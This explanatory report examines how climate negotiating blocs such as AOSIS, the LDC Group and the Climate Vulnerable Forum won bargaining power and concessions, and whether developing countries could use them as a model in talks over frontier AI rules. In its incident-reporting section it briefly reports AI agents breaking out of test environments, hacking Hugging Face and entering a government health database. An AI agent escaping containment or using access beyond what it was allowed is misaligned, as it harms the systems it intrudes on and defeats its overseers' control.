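# What climate negotiating blocs can teach developing countries about bargaining over AI rules

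## Which climate blocs are meant, and why are they proposed as a model for AI?

In late September 2026, nearly every government gave a speech at the high-level week of the UN General Assembly. Of the 194 speakers, 128 raised artificial intelligence (AI), up from five four years earlier. Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh, the Assembly's president, gave these figures when he closed the debate. According to Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026), he added that more delegations had spoken about AI than about climate change or human rights. A mention may be only a sentence long, so the count is a much better measure of attention than of agreement.

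At about the same time António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, compared the debate over AI with the one over climate change. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, paraphrased him as saying that developing countries should have an equal voice in dealing with both. On 16 September he had told reporters that the world faced "three existential threats", listed in Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026) as runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities.

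Since the early 1990s, poor and climate-vulnerable states have negotiated in climate talks as blocs, groups that coordinate their positions and often speak with one voice. Supporters credit the blocs with concessions that these states could hardly have won alone, including a fund for "loss and damage", the harm from climate change that cutting emissions and adapting do not prevent. Many of the same states now want a say over AI. They belong to what diplomats call the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. The label is political and covers countries with very different incomes and interests.

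### How the climate talks work

Climate talks take place under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a treaty that governments agreed in 1992. Its parties meet every year at a Conference of the Parties (COP), the first of which took place in Berlin in 1995. Worley (2023), in *What are the main factions at COP*, gives the number of governments as 197. Each conference has a new president, who has to steer them all to one result.

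Parties to the UN climate convention decide by consensus, which means that the president adopts a text only if no party formally objects. They do so by default, because they never agreed on the draft rule that would have let them vote, and the meaning of consensus is not strictly fixed. At COP16 in Cancún in 2010, the conference's Mexican president declared the decisions adopted over Bolivia's objection, on the ground that consensus did not require unanimity. A small state therefore cannot count on stopping a text alone, but a president would find it much harder to overrule forty objectors. Consensus also ties unrelated subjects together. A long-term observer of the talks told Worley that some agendas "will be held hostage for others to be resolved".

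The principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" also matters here. All states share the duty to protect the climate, but states that are richer and have emitted more in the past carry heavier duties. In 1992 the negotiators put this into practice by listing countries in two annexes to the convention. Annex I names the industrialised countries and the former communist economies of Europe, which were to lead in cutting emissions. Annex II is a shorter list of the wealthy Western states, Japan and the European Union, which were also to help the rest of the world pay. Developing countries appear on neither list. The lists have hardly changed since, although some countries outside them have grown rich. Worley describes the older donors' irritation with two of these, South Korea and Singapore, for not taking on the duties of wealthy states.

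### The blocs

Six groups matter for the comparison with AI.

| Bloc | Began | Members | Permanent office |
|---|---|---|---|
| G77 and China | 1964 | More than 130 | Small office in New York; the chair changes yearly |
| Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) | 1990 | 39 | None; the chair's UN mission does the work |
| African Group | 1995 | 54 | None; the chair rotates |
| Least Developed Countries (LDC) Group | About 2000 | 43 | None; outside institutes give support |
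| Like-Minded Developing Countries | 2012 | Some two dozen, not fixed | None |
| Climate Vulnerable Forum (CVF) and V20 | 2009 and 2015 | About 70 | Accra, Ghana |

The G77 takes its name from the 77 developing countries that formed it at a UN trade conference in 1964. China associates itself with the group but does not count itself as an ordinary member, so the bloc is called "the G77 and China". It negotiates jointly across the UN, on climate and many other subjects, and includes both oil exporters and islands that rising seas may submerge. Emily Wilkinson of ODI, a London think tank, told Worley that when the smaller groups inside the G77 agree, a coordinator speaks first for everybody, and the smaller groups then support that statement and add their own arguments. When they cannot agree, she said, the G77 does not negotiate as one bloc on that subject.

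AOSIS is much more closely knit. Ahuja's *AOSIS and the Politics of Climate Survival* dates it to 1990, before the convention existed. Carlos Fuller of Belize, its chief climate negotiator from 2019 to 2020, told Worley that its technical working groups meet nearly every day during the talks and that its ambassadors also meet. Its members share exposure to the sea, but they need not be poor or strictly islands. They include Singapore, which is wealthy, and Belize, which is mostly on the Central American mainland.

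The African Group has negotiated as a bloc since COP1. Its case rests on the disparity between Africa's share of global emissions, which is less than 4%, and the harm the continent stands to suffer from climate change. Critics have complained that South Africa and Egypt steer the group. A spokesperson denied this to Worley, saying the group agrees its positions by consensus.

The LDC Group consists of the states that the UN classes as least developed, based on income, health, education and vulnerability to shocks, so its membership changes with the UN's list. Bangladesh, Nepal and Laos were due to leave the list on 24 November 2026. Xinhua's *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation* (2026) reported that the General Assembly gave Bangladesh three more years at the end of October, in view of economic uncertainty and external shocks, and approved the same request from Nepal.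 IANS's *UN extends Nepal, Bangladesh's LDC graduation preparatory period to 2029* (2026) gives 24 November 2029 as the new date for both. Both countries had a good deal to lose by leaving, since least developed countries can sell to the European market free of duties and quotas.

So only Laos left. The WTO (2026), which oversees world trade rules, counts 43 countries on the list, down from 46 when Worley wrote three years earlier, and 13 of the 43 are on the path to leaving. If all of them leave and nobody joins, the group will have 30 members. A bloc whose members share poverty shrinks as they prosper. AOSIS, the island group, does not have this problem, and four of the departing countries (Comoros, Kiribati, the Solomon Islands and Tuvalu) would keep their seats in it.

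The Like-Minded Developing Countries, which include China, India and Saudi Arabia, are united by their defence of the 1992 division between developed and developing countries and the duties that go with it, rather than by small size or special vulnerability. People who propose "the climate blocs" as a model for weak states usually mean the island states, the least developed countries and the Climate Vulnerable Forum, not this group.

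Eleven states founded the Forum in the Maldives in November 2009, a few weeks before the Copenhagen conference, so that leaders of countries highly exposed to climate change could agree on declarations and press them on others. Its finance ministers set up the V20 in 2015, with twenty members at first, to take up debt, insurance and climate finance with lenders such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. The Forum is not a formal negotiating group in the UN talks, and at a COP its members speak through the G77, the African Group, AOSIS or the LDC Group.

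The blocs' memberships overlap heavily. Comoros, an island state off East Africa, belongs to the G77, the African Group, AOSIS, the LDC Group and the Forum. The chairs make use of this overlap. Fuller said that the AOSIS and LDC chairs coordinate before each COP, and that the two groups were "fully aligned" on money for adaptation and on the loss and damage fund.

### What rules for frontier AI would cover

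Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models. Proposals for international rules on them cover testing before release, incident reporting, limits on dangerous capabilities, pacing, and terms of access. At the UN, all five were still proposals in December 2026.

Testing before release means checking a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the public can use it. On 24 November, Guterres asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). It matters a great deal who does the checking. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported that the French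 president, Emmanuel Macron, wants every region to be able to audit the models it uses without relying on a few private companies. Most developing countries are far from having that capacity.

Incident reporting would oblige companies or governments to tell others when an AI system goes seriously wrong, or nearly does. Two recent incidents involved OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In July 2026, a swarm of them broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that another had got into a government health statistics database. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes both as background to the Security Council's meeting that day, its first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.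 At the meeting, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared mechanism for reporting one, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

Limits on dangerous capabilities would forbid certain uses of AI or keep certain abilities out of publicly available models. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested to the same meeting that states begin with narrow agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

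Pacing means slowing or staging the development of frontier AI so that safety work can keep up. In September, Guterres said that voluntary pauses that are isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied would not solve the problem, though he did not ask for a pause himself, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Climate negotiators know this difficulty well, because a country that cuts emissions alone bears the cost while others carry on.

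Terms of access cover who may use the strongest models, at what price and under whose conditions, and who gets the computing power, or compute, to run them or build their own. Developing countries have a stake in these terms, though its size is very uncertain. The World Bank has said that AI could let them achieve a century's worth of development in a decade if they close their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The IMF estimates that sub-Saharan Africa could gain about 4% over the next decade under the right conditions. The two figures measure different things, but they are far enough apart to support very different negotiating positions.

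### From the comparison to a model

The argument for using climate blocs as a model for AI starts with the divide between the countries that create a risk and those that bear it. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and should not simply receive standards they had little part in writing. The African Group makes a similar complaint about emissions. In November, Guterres said that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it, and that they are not equally able to deal with its dangers, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

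The institutions are also similar. The UN now has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all 193 member states, and a Scientific Panel of 40 experts that, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, is meant to supply every government with the same evidence. Some of the same people are involved too. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, is best known abroad for her campaign to reform climate finance, and her country took over the presidency of the Climate Vulnerable Forum in 2024. In November 2026 she hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, where participants proposed shared regional pools of the specialised chips that AI needs. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that Guterres urged governments there to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. His term ends in December, so the deadline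 will fall to his successor.

None of this amounts to a bloc, and an equal voice could mean 128 separate speeches, roughly what the Assembly heard in September. In the climate talks, blocs turned many speeches into a few demands, and the need for consensus gave the other side a reason to listen. AI has no settled equivalent of the COP, and the United States, the leading power in the field, does not want one. According to Global Times, President Donald Trump told the Assembly that his country rejected outright any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council against letting dialogue drift toward global governance.

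Whether groups such as the LDC Group, AOSIS and the Climate Vulnerable Forum offer developing countries a model for shaping the rules on frontier AI depends on how they gained influence, what commitments and money it won them, and whether the conditions that helped them are also present for AI.

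## How can a group of weak states gain bargaining power?

Bargaining power is the ability to move a negotiated outcome towards what one wants, and small states have very little of it by the usual measures. Even combined, the members of AOSIS have less than 1% of the world's territory, population, economic output or greenhouse gas emissions (Betzold, Castro and Weiler, 2012, *AOSIS in the UNFCCC negotiations*).

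Habeeb argued in *Power and Tactics in International Negotiation* (1988) that military strength is a misleading guide to who wins a negotiation. He distinguished a state's overall power, or total resources, from its power on the issue in dispute and its tactical power, which is how it uses what it has during the talks. Power on an issue depends on how badly each side wants a settlement, how far it could get the result by acting alone, and how good its alternatives to the talks are.

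In climate talks, a big emitter has great power because no agreement can limit warming unless it acts. An island state can do almost nothing about warming alone, and it still faces the rising sea if the talks fail. It therefore has to rely mainly on tactics to gain bargaining power.

Jones (2014), in *When Do ‘Weak’ States Win?*, studied when tactics are enough. She examined ten trade negotiations since the 1960s between European states and African, Caribbean and Pacific countries, and compared what the Europeans wanted at the start with what they had at the end. The Europeans got more or less what they wanted in six cases, but in the other four there was a wide gap between their aims and the outcome.

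Larger groups did not consistently win better deals. Eighteen French-speaking African countries negotiated together for the 1963 agreement, received a take-it-or-leave-it offer that met none of their core demands, and accepted it with very modest changes. Nigeria, negotiating alone, won substantial concessions in its 1966 agreement. A joint group of 46 countries did very well in 1975, but gained little in five more negotiations over the next 25 years, even as it grew to 79 members.

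Jones found that weak states did well when they could walk away without losing anything, when the Europeans attached strategic value to an agreement, and when they had the leadership and skill to use these advantages. They needed both a good position and a strategy for using it. The ten cases all come from a single relationship, so they cannot establish a general law, but in them the weaker side was better at resisting European demands than at winning new benefits.

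### The value of being able to walk away

A party's outside option is what it gets if there is no agreement, or if it makes a deal with others instead. Under a rule the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, each side gets its outside option plus half of the gain from agreeing, so a party with a better outside option gets more.

Suppose a deal between a group of powerful states and a bloc of weak ones is worth 100 in total. Without it, the powerful states would get 40 and the bloc 10, so the deal creates a gain of 50. If the two sides split that gain equally, the powerful states end up with 65 and the bloc with 35.

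Now suppose the powerful states can make a deal among themselves that is worth 85. Together the two outside options come to 95, so bringing in the bloc adds only 5. Each side gets half of that, and the bloc ends with 12.5. The bloc has the same members, needs and arguments as before, but its share has fallen by almost two thirds because the others need it less.

The arithmetic reduces to one line:

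bloc's result = ½ × (value of the deal + bloc's outside option − powerful states' outside option)

The bloc therefore gains half a point for every point by which it improves its own alternative or worsens the other side's. Most of the tactics weak states use in climate talks target the other side's alternative, by trying to make a deal without the bloc slower, less legitimate or harder for some of the powerful states to accept.

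The rule simplifies by treating the bloc as one player, although its members must still divide the 35 and may have different outside options. It also assumes that both sides know all the values and can split the gain in any proportion, which is hardly true of emissions cuts. Rasmusen (2020) observed in *Back to Bargaining Basics* that economists have no standard model of how bargaining among many parties proceeds. In his two-player model, the more risk-averse player gets the smaller share, which puts a poor country at a disadvantage if it could not withstand a breakdown in talks.

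### Binding oneself

The even split is only one possible result. In the first example, the powerful states will accept anything above 40, so the bloc could get any amount between 10 and 60. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "weakness is often strength" in bargaining over such a range, because a party gains by giving up its own freedom to concede, provided the other side can see that it has done so.

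Thomas Schelling gave the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Paying more would now leave him worse off than not buying, so a seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

Governments rarely make such bets. Instead, they can send a negotiator whose instructions are hard to change, or announce a demand so publicly that retreat would be humiliating. Schelling thought a demand is easier to hold to when it rests on a principle than when it is just a number, since there is seldom a convincing reason to stop at one number rather than the next. A bloc can use all of these tactics. When 39 governments have agreed a mandate at home, their chair can truthfully say she has no authority to change it on the spot.

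Binding itself to a position helps a party claim more of the bargaining range but does not widen the range. In the example, if the bloc binds itself to a share of 50, powerful states with an outside option of 40 should give in. If their outside option is 85, they will leave, and the bloc gets 10. Both sides may also bind themselves to incompatible positions, in which case there is no deal.

Richard Ned Lebow argued in *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) that Schelling's approach relied too heavily on microeconomics and an American view of the Cold War, and that it misdescribed the crises in Cuba and Vietnam to which Schelling applied it. His warning also applies to climate talks, where negotiators meet year after year and a delegation that refuses to move on one subject will need the goodwill of the same people on the next.

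### Where blocs get their power

Weak states must first decide whom to join. Narlikar (2003), in *International Trade and Developing Countries*, found that building a coalition is difficult and takes a lot of resources, and that states need to choose their allies carefully. She contrasted blocs, whose members share ideas and an identity across many subjects, with alliances, which states form to win on one issue and which may include rich countries. In the trade talks of the 1980s, the G-10, a bloc of developing countries, opposed negotiations on services. The "Café au Lait" coalition, led by Colombia and Switzerland, was an alliance of developing and developed states. AOSIS has features of both, since its members share an identity but came together over a single danger, climate change.

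The early record of the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) is the best-studied case of weak states gaining influence in climate talks. In *Borrowing power to influence international negotiations* (2010), Carola Betzold examined the years from 1990 to 1997 and argued that states with little power can draw on outside sources of it. She concluded that AOSIS shaped the negotiations much more than the distribution of power would have predicted. In her account, it borrowed power from shared principles, other states' self-interest, outside experts and campaigners, and the procedures of the talks. Her work and later studies point to seven mechanisms by which weak states can gain bargaining power.

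**Withholding consensus.** A bloc's threat to object works only if the others want the decision, the bloc can accept leaving without it, and its members stay united under pressure. Vulnerable states can rarely accept leaving with nothing. *Bloc Party* (Waite, 2020) studied AILAC, a group of Latin American states, using its written submissions from 2013 to 2018 and interviews with its delegates. AILAC rarely blocked decisions, although the rules would have allowed it, and preferred to make proposals, persuade others and build coalitions. Saudi Arabia, which loses oil revenue if the talks succeed, has obstructed them far more freely.

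Fear of punishment also weakens the veto. *The power of the “weak” and international organizations* (Snidal, Hale and colleagues, 2024) points out that pressure and possible retaliation deter weak states from using their formal votes. It cites research on governments that stay away from controversial votes at the UN General Assembly because absence attracts less notice than abstention. Powerful states may also settle matters before the formal decision. *New Faces in the Green Room* (Patel, 2007) describes how "consensus" at the WTO traditionally emerged from small meetings that the largest traders dominated. A bloc therefore has to be represented in the small meetings as well as the formal ones.

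Weak states can gain bargaining power by pooling delegates and expertise. Many small island states sent only one or two people to the climate talks, too few to prepare for parallel meetings or even follow them. By dividing the work, the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) could take part fully from an early stage. This takes little formal organisation. AOSIS has no permanent office, fixed budget or formal charter, according to *Why small, climate-vulnerable island states punch well above their weight* (Wilkinson and Gmeiner, 2025). But members must trust one another and want similar things, because a joint position is a compromise. The further a member's own preference is from that position, the more it gives up by joining, as Betzold and colleagues explain.

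A group of weak states can gain bargaining power from its moral standing. In climate talks, small island states argued that they had done least to cause climate change and would suffer first. Such an appeal needs an audience and a principle that the other side already accepts. The islands relied on the polluter-pays and precautionary principles, which rich countries had endorsed, so a rich country could not easily reject the reasoning even if it refused the request. It also helps if the target cares about its reputation. Some researchers attribute China's more constructive role in climate talks partly to its wish for international prestige.

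Claims to special vulnerability can offend allies, however. Before the Cancún conference, small island states cited an earlier UN text that listed the particularly vulnerable countries and left out Latin America. Colombia and others objected. Waite, citing a study by Oculi and Stephenson, writes that the islands had to promise not to insist that they alone were the most vulnerable.

**Alliance with science.** The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) based its demands on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and on research from non-governmental organisations. At the Copenhagen conference in 2009, it combined this evidence with a moral case in its slogan "1.5 to stay alive", which called for limiting warming to 1.5°C. This tactic shifts the argument from power to evidence. It requires findings that favour the bloc, a scientific body that both sides trust, and delegates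 or advisers who can turn findings into demands. Saudi Arabia and its allies responded by stressing uncertainty and disputing the panel's reports.

**Alliance with richer states.** AOSIS worked closely with the European Union, partly by persuading other governments that cutting emissions served their own interests. In the worked example, powerful states could reach 85 on their own only if they agreed among themselves. If some of them will not sign without the weak states, a deal without the weak states is worth much less, and the bloc's share rises. This works only if the powerful states are really divided, and it leaves the bloc exposed to its ally's priorities. In the early 2000s the European Union accepted looser rules for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emission cuts, to keep other developed countries in.

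**Drafting text early** lets a state influence what the others argue about, because negotiators find it easier to amend an existing draft than to start a new one. AOSIS was the first party to propose a protocol to the climate convention. Larson's study of its position papers from 1994 classed 87.8% of their content as collaborative or cooperative, most of it proposals. Drafting early takes lawyers, technical knowledge and an agenda that others have not yet filled. It helps much less in a forum where a few governments circulate a finished text.

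Weak states can gain bargaining power by linking issues. In Schelling's example, two parties negotiate over two projects, each of which costs 3 and is worth 2 to one party and 4 to the other. If they negotiate the projects separately, the party that values them more has to pay for both, because the other won't pay 3 for something worth 2. If the keener party can refuse to do either project unless each party carries out one, the other will agree, because it pays 3 for benefits of 4. The keener party's net gain then rises from 2 to 5. Vulnerable states are usually the keener party, so they have good reason to link issues.

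Linking issues works only if the parties value them differently and can trade them in one negotiation. In Heather McKibben's statistical analysis of bargaining within the European Union, published on an LSE blog, both strong and weak states were highly likely to offer concessions when they wanted to win on different issues, and very unlikely to when they wanted to win on the same one. Such trades are harder when separate institutions handle each issue. Rich states can also link issues, by offering individual members of a bloc something they want on another issue.

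All seven mechanisms therefore depend partly on the forum. Sonia Rolland argued in *Developing Country Coalitions at the WTO* (2007) that the WTO might have to change its law and practice to suit coalitions if smaller and poorer members were to participate more fully.

### Borrowed experts

Several of these mechanisms require lawyers and scientists whom small states do not employ. AOSIS worked with non-profit organisations to create a shared pool of technical and legal advice. FIELD, a group of international lawyers in London, was among the most important of these organisations. Donor governments and foundations have often paid for such help.

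Critics say donor support creates dependence. Donors choose which subjects to fund and may favor the ones they want on the agenda. Consultants can do the work that would have trained officials, then take their knowledge with them when their contracts end. The conflict of interest is sharpest when the funder is also the opponent. During its trade talks with African, Caribbean and Pacific countries in the 2000s, the European Union paid for studies, workshops and negotiation training for the officials facing it. It is hard for officials to take a tough line against a government that paid for their travel, or to be sure that the advice they receive stays confidential.

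For the smallest states, though, the alternative to an outside expert is often no expert at all. Small states have also fought for outside help. St Lucia, in the Caribbean, successfully challenged a WTO rule that admitted only government officials to hearings, which won states the right to bring in outside lawyers. Donor money also doesn't necessarily secure a state's agreement. The European Union's trade talks of the 2000s are one of the four cases in which Jones found a wide gap between what the Europeans wanted and what they got.

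Outside support carries less risk of bias when it comes from a fund with several donors or an intermediary with no stake in the outcome. A group is also better off instructing its own lawyers than receiving finished papers, and its member states need a few experienced negotiators who stay in post long enough to judge the advice. Dependence on donors probably matters less in talks on emission cuts, where AOSIS and its European donors wanted similar things, than in talks on climate finance, where the donors would be paying.

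## What have the climate blocs won, and was it their doing?

Betzold found that the small island states had more influence than their size would predict, but that finding covers only the years up to 1997, and their best-known gains came later. Supporters of the vulnerable states usually point to the 1.5°C goal in the 2015 Paris Agreement, the fund for loss and damage, special treatment for islands and least developed countries, and an opinion from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court. A gain shows bargaining power only if other governments would not have granted it anyway, and its value depends on what the blocs gave up to get it.

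### The 1.5°C goal

In 1996, European Union ministers proposed limiting warming to 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures. By the Copenhagen conference of 2009, most large countries had accepted that limit, but the island states had not. In 2008, AOSIS commissioned scientists at Germany's Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research to study the effects of 2°C of warming, according to Webster's *A brief history of the 1.5C target*. Tuvalu's former negotiator said the work made clear that warming above 2°C would be disastrous for his country. AOSIS first proposed a 1.5°C limit at that year's talks in Poznań, Poland, according to Fletcher and Hare's *Why 1.5C matters*.

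Speaking for AOSIS at Copenhagen, Grenada's prime minister, Tillman Thomas, called for a treaty that would keep warming well below 1.5°C (Common Dreams, 2015). China and India did not support the figure, and Tuvalu took some of the blame for splitting the developing countries. Webster cites an account of the final hours in which Chinese delegates wanted 1.5°C removed from the text and Mohamed Nasheed, president of the Maldives, asked how they could ask his country to go extinct. The resulting Copenhagen Accord set the goal at 2°C and promised only to consider 1.5°C later. Eventually 141 countries joined it, some after offers of aid.

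A year later, in Cancún, governments made 2°C the official goal under the convention and agreed to review by 2015 whether to tighten it to 1.5°C. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, describes the review as a way to ease the deadlock. The vulnerable states had accepted a goal they thought unsafe, and in return they got an official process for contesting it. That process was due to end in the year that governments later chose for agreeing a new treaty.

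The review included a "structured expert dialogue", in which government delegates questioned scientists directly. Ourbak and Magnan (2017), in *The Paris Agreement and climate change negotiations*, credit AOSIS with initiating it. Between June 2013 and February 2015, 53 experts gave 60 presentations and delegates asked about 260 questions, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015). The islands had difficulty because scientists had published little about a world at 1.5°C. Experts from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) improvised a comparison. They rated each key risk on a scale with steps such as "very low" and "low", and estimated that risks would be half a step higher on average at 2°C than at 1.5°C.

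The dialogue's two facilitators concluded that governments should stop treating 2°C as a "guardrail" up to which everybody was safe, and instead see it as a "defence line" to be pushed as low as possible. But they wrote that the science on 1.5°C was less robust, and that meeting such a limit would cost more and depend more heavily on removing carbon dioxide from the air. Their advice to keep warming "well below 2 °C" is almost exactly the first half of the goal that governments adopted in Paris, but getting 1.5°C into the second half required a political campaign.

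By then more than 70% of the convention's parties supported 1.5°C, according to Petra Tschakert, an IPCC author who took part in the expert dialogue. The rich countries and large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil preferred 2°C. Tschakert's *1.5°C or 2°C* (2015) also describes how little a majority could achieve on its own. At an IPCC meeting in Yokohama in March 2014, the draft of an important chart had dotted lines at 2°C and 4°C. Saint Lucia, backed by several islands and by Mali, France and Germany, asked for another at 1.5°C. Others objected that this would amount to policy advice. A compromise with lines at every half degree also failed, and the panel published the chart with no lines. In June 2015 Saudi Arabia and others stopped the dialogue's conclusions from going formally to the negotiators of the new treaty, according to Climate Action Network's *Remember the Science*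 (2015).

The Climate Vulnerable Forum worked from outside the negotiating rooms. It held five regional meetings in 2014 and 2015 and ran a public campaign under the hashtag #1o5C. When its leaders met in Paris, 23 countries joined the existing 20, according to WMO's *Vulnerable States call for zero emissions*. The Forum set out its demands on 30 November, as the conference opened and twelve days before the Paris Agreement (Climate Vulnerable Forum, 2015). Because it did not have to reach agreement with anyone, it could ask for a lot.

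| The Forum's demand | What governments agreed in Paris |
|---|---|
| Hold warming below 1.5°C by 2100 | Hold warming "well below" 2°C and pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C |
| Global emissions to peak by 2020 at the latest | A peak as soon as possible, with no date |
| Full decarbonisation by 2050 | Balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century |
| Legally binding emission commitments for major emitters | Each country sets its own target and has no legal duty to meet it |
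| A five-year cycle to review and raise commitments | A new national pledge every five years |
| A process to raise finance for loss and damage | A separate article on loss and damage, with no funding attached |

The Forum got the five-year cycle and part of the temperature goal. It did not get binding emissions cuts, which would have cost the big emitters the most.

Even the partial success surprised many delegates. Every major bloc backed 2°C as the conference began, according to BusinessGreen's *Paris climate talks*. An adviser to Saint Lucia wrote in Climate Analytics' *Turning up the heat* (2015) that 114 governments supported 1.5°C by the halfway point, despite objections from Saudi Arabia in particular. He thought the French hosts had understood that they would get no agreement without a meaningful reference to 1.5°C. Saint Lucia's environment minister, James Fletcher, helped lead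 the consultations that produced that reference.

Richer states also had their own reasons to help. Tony de Brum of the Marshall Islands helped assemble the High Ambition Coalition, an alliance of developed and vulnerable developing states that went public in the second week of the Paris talks. The European Union and the United States wanted regular reviews and common reporting rules, and they could press China and India for these more easily with small island states on their side.

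The 1.5°C goal would probably not have taken the form it did without the blocs. No major power had asked for it, and several resisted it for six years. Benjamin and Thomas (2019), in *1.5 To Stay Alive?*, describe a long struggle led by AOSIS and attribute the result mainly to the expert dialogue. Ourbak and Magnan say the islands succeeded together with other actors, including the Forum and the High Ambition Coalition. Most of the detailed accounts come from people who were close to the winning side. Timothée Ourbak worked with island delegations for the French presidency, and James Fletcher and his science adviser, Bill Hare, negotiated for Saint Lucia. Their accounts fit the sequence of texts, though, and Fletcher and Hare acknowledge that big emitters tried to reduce 1.5°C to a non-binding aspiration. The wording "pursue efforts" suggests that the emitters partly succeeded.

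### Loss and damage

The demand for compensation is older than the climate convention. Robert Van Lierop, an American civil rights lawyer who represented newly independent Vanuatu at the UN, was the first chair of AOSIS. In December 1991, during the negotiations on the convention, he proposed an International Insurance Pool through which industrialised countries would pay small islands and low-lying coastal states for losses from sea-level rise. According to Toussaint's *Loss and Damage, Climate Victims, and International Climate Law* (2023), Michael Wilford, a maritime and insurance lawyer working as a consultant to FIELD, did most of the drafting.

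Wilford borrowed from existing treaties on nuclear accidents and oil spills. Half of the bill would be divided among industrialised countries by national income and half by carbon dioxide emissions in the previous year:

a country's share = ½ × (its share of the group's income) + ½ × (its share of the group's emissions)

A country with 30% of the group's income and 40% of its emissions would have paid 35% of the cost. No country would have paid for at least ten years, and payments would then have begun only once the sea had risen by an agreed amount and at an agreed rate. The scheme did not require anyone to admit fault, and it ignored emissions from earlier decades. Even so, industrialised countries opposed it strongly, and it was dropped from the final text in 1992.

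The large developing countries did not firmly support the islands either. At a meeting in Kuala Lumpur in early 1992, the G77, led by India, China and Brazil, agreed to soften its language on guilt and historical responsibility, and a paragraph on compensation was lost. Its members wanted to keep the United States, then the largest emitter, in the treaty. American negotiators also removed the text that gave developed countries' large share of emissions as the reason they should lead. Toussaint argues that this turned a question of responsibility into one of capacity and goodwill.

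The phrase "loss and damage" first entered a negotiated UN climate text in the Bali Action Plan of 2007, which created no means of acting on it (The Diplomat, 2022). In 2008 AOSIS proposed a mechanism combining insurance, compensation and risk management. Five years later, at COP19 in Warsaw, G77 negotiators walked out of a late-night session over the issue, and the conference set up the Warsaw International Mechanism. Its committee was to improve knowledge, coordinate the organisations involved and strengthen action and support, but it had no money to give out. Governments placed the mechanism under the existing framework for adaptation, against the wishes of many developing countries, which saw loss and damage as what happens when adaptation is no longer enough.

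AOSIS won that second argument in Paris. Article 8 of the agreement treats loss and damage separately from adaptation. In return, AOSIS accepted paragraph 51 of the accompanying decision, which says the article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". The United States and many other rich countries had made this a condition. Ourbak and Magnan still count Article 8 as a clear success, though one weakened by that paragraph and by the lack of funding. According to Chatham House, lawyers generally understand paragraph 51 to leave claims in national and international courts open, so the islands gave up less than the wording might suggest.

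At COP26 in Glasgow in 2021, the G77 and China proposed a loss and damage finance facility on behalf of 134 developing countries. Developed countries refused and offered a series of discussions instead. In June 2022 the G77 proposed putting the funding on the agenda of the next conference, COP27 in Sharm el-Sheikh. Governments accepted this only on the first day of the conference, after long consultations and with a statement from its Egyptian president that the item would not involve liability or compensation. Vanuatu's climate minister, Ralph Regenvanu, said his government would consider the talks a failure without a new fund (Rowling, *COP27 will be 'failure' without new climate fund, says Vanuatu*).

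On 20 November 2022 the conference decided to establish "new funding arrangements" and, within them, a fund. It included both as a compromise with governments that wanted alternatives to a fund. The conference left open who would pay into the fund, who would receive money from it and who would run it.

Several things had changed since 1991. Pakistan, which chaired the G77, had suffered devastating floods a few months earlier, so the demand came from a country of more than 200 million people as well as from small islands. The European Union dropped its opposition in the last days, on condition that the fund focus on particularly vulnerable countries and draw on a wider range of donors. The United States then gave way too. In *The power of the process*, Gebreyes (2026) credits the Egyptian presidency with the final political push, after years of incremental work.

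The islands clearly came up with the idea themselves, and they kept it alive for 31 years. The timing of the breakthrough owed much more to the unity of the G77, a disaster and a change of mind in Europe. Toussaint, who dislikes the bargain, points out that the talks moved further from compensation with each new body. The American climate envoy, John Kerry, told Congress that his country would not pay climate reparations. The blocs won a fund that relies on voluntary contributions, and its size has been a separate struggle.

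### Special status

Countries have gained recognition as special cases more quietly, and usually with less resistance. In the 1992 convention, governments agreed to consider the needs of small island countries, which come first in Article 4.8's list of vulnerable places, and of the least developed countries, which are the sole subject of Article 4.9.

Later decisions built on this by giving small island states and least developed countries seats and services. Small island states have their own seat on the COP's bureau, an 11-member committee that helps the president run the conference, in addition to the seats of the UN's five regions. The boards of the Adaptation Fund and the Green Climate Fund each reserve one seat for small islands and one for least developed countries. On the board of the loss and damage fund, each group has two of the 26 seats. These seats let the groups see documents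 early and speak before a decision is made, but do not give them a veto. Climate blocs without a category of their own, such as AILAC, have to compete for regional seats.

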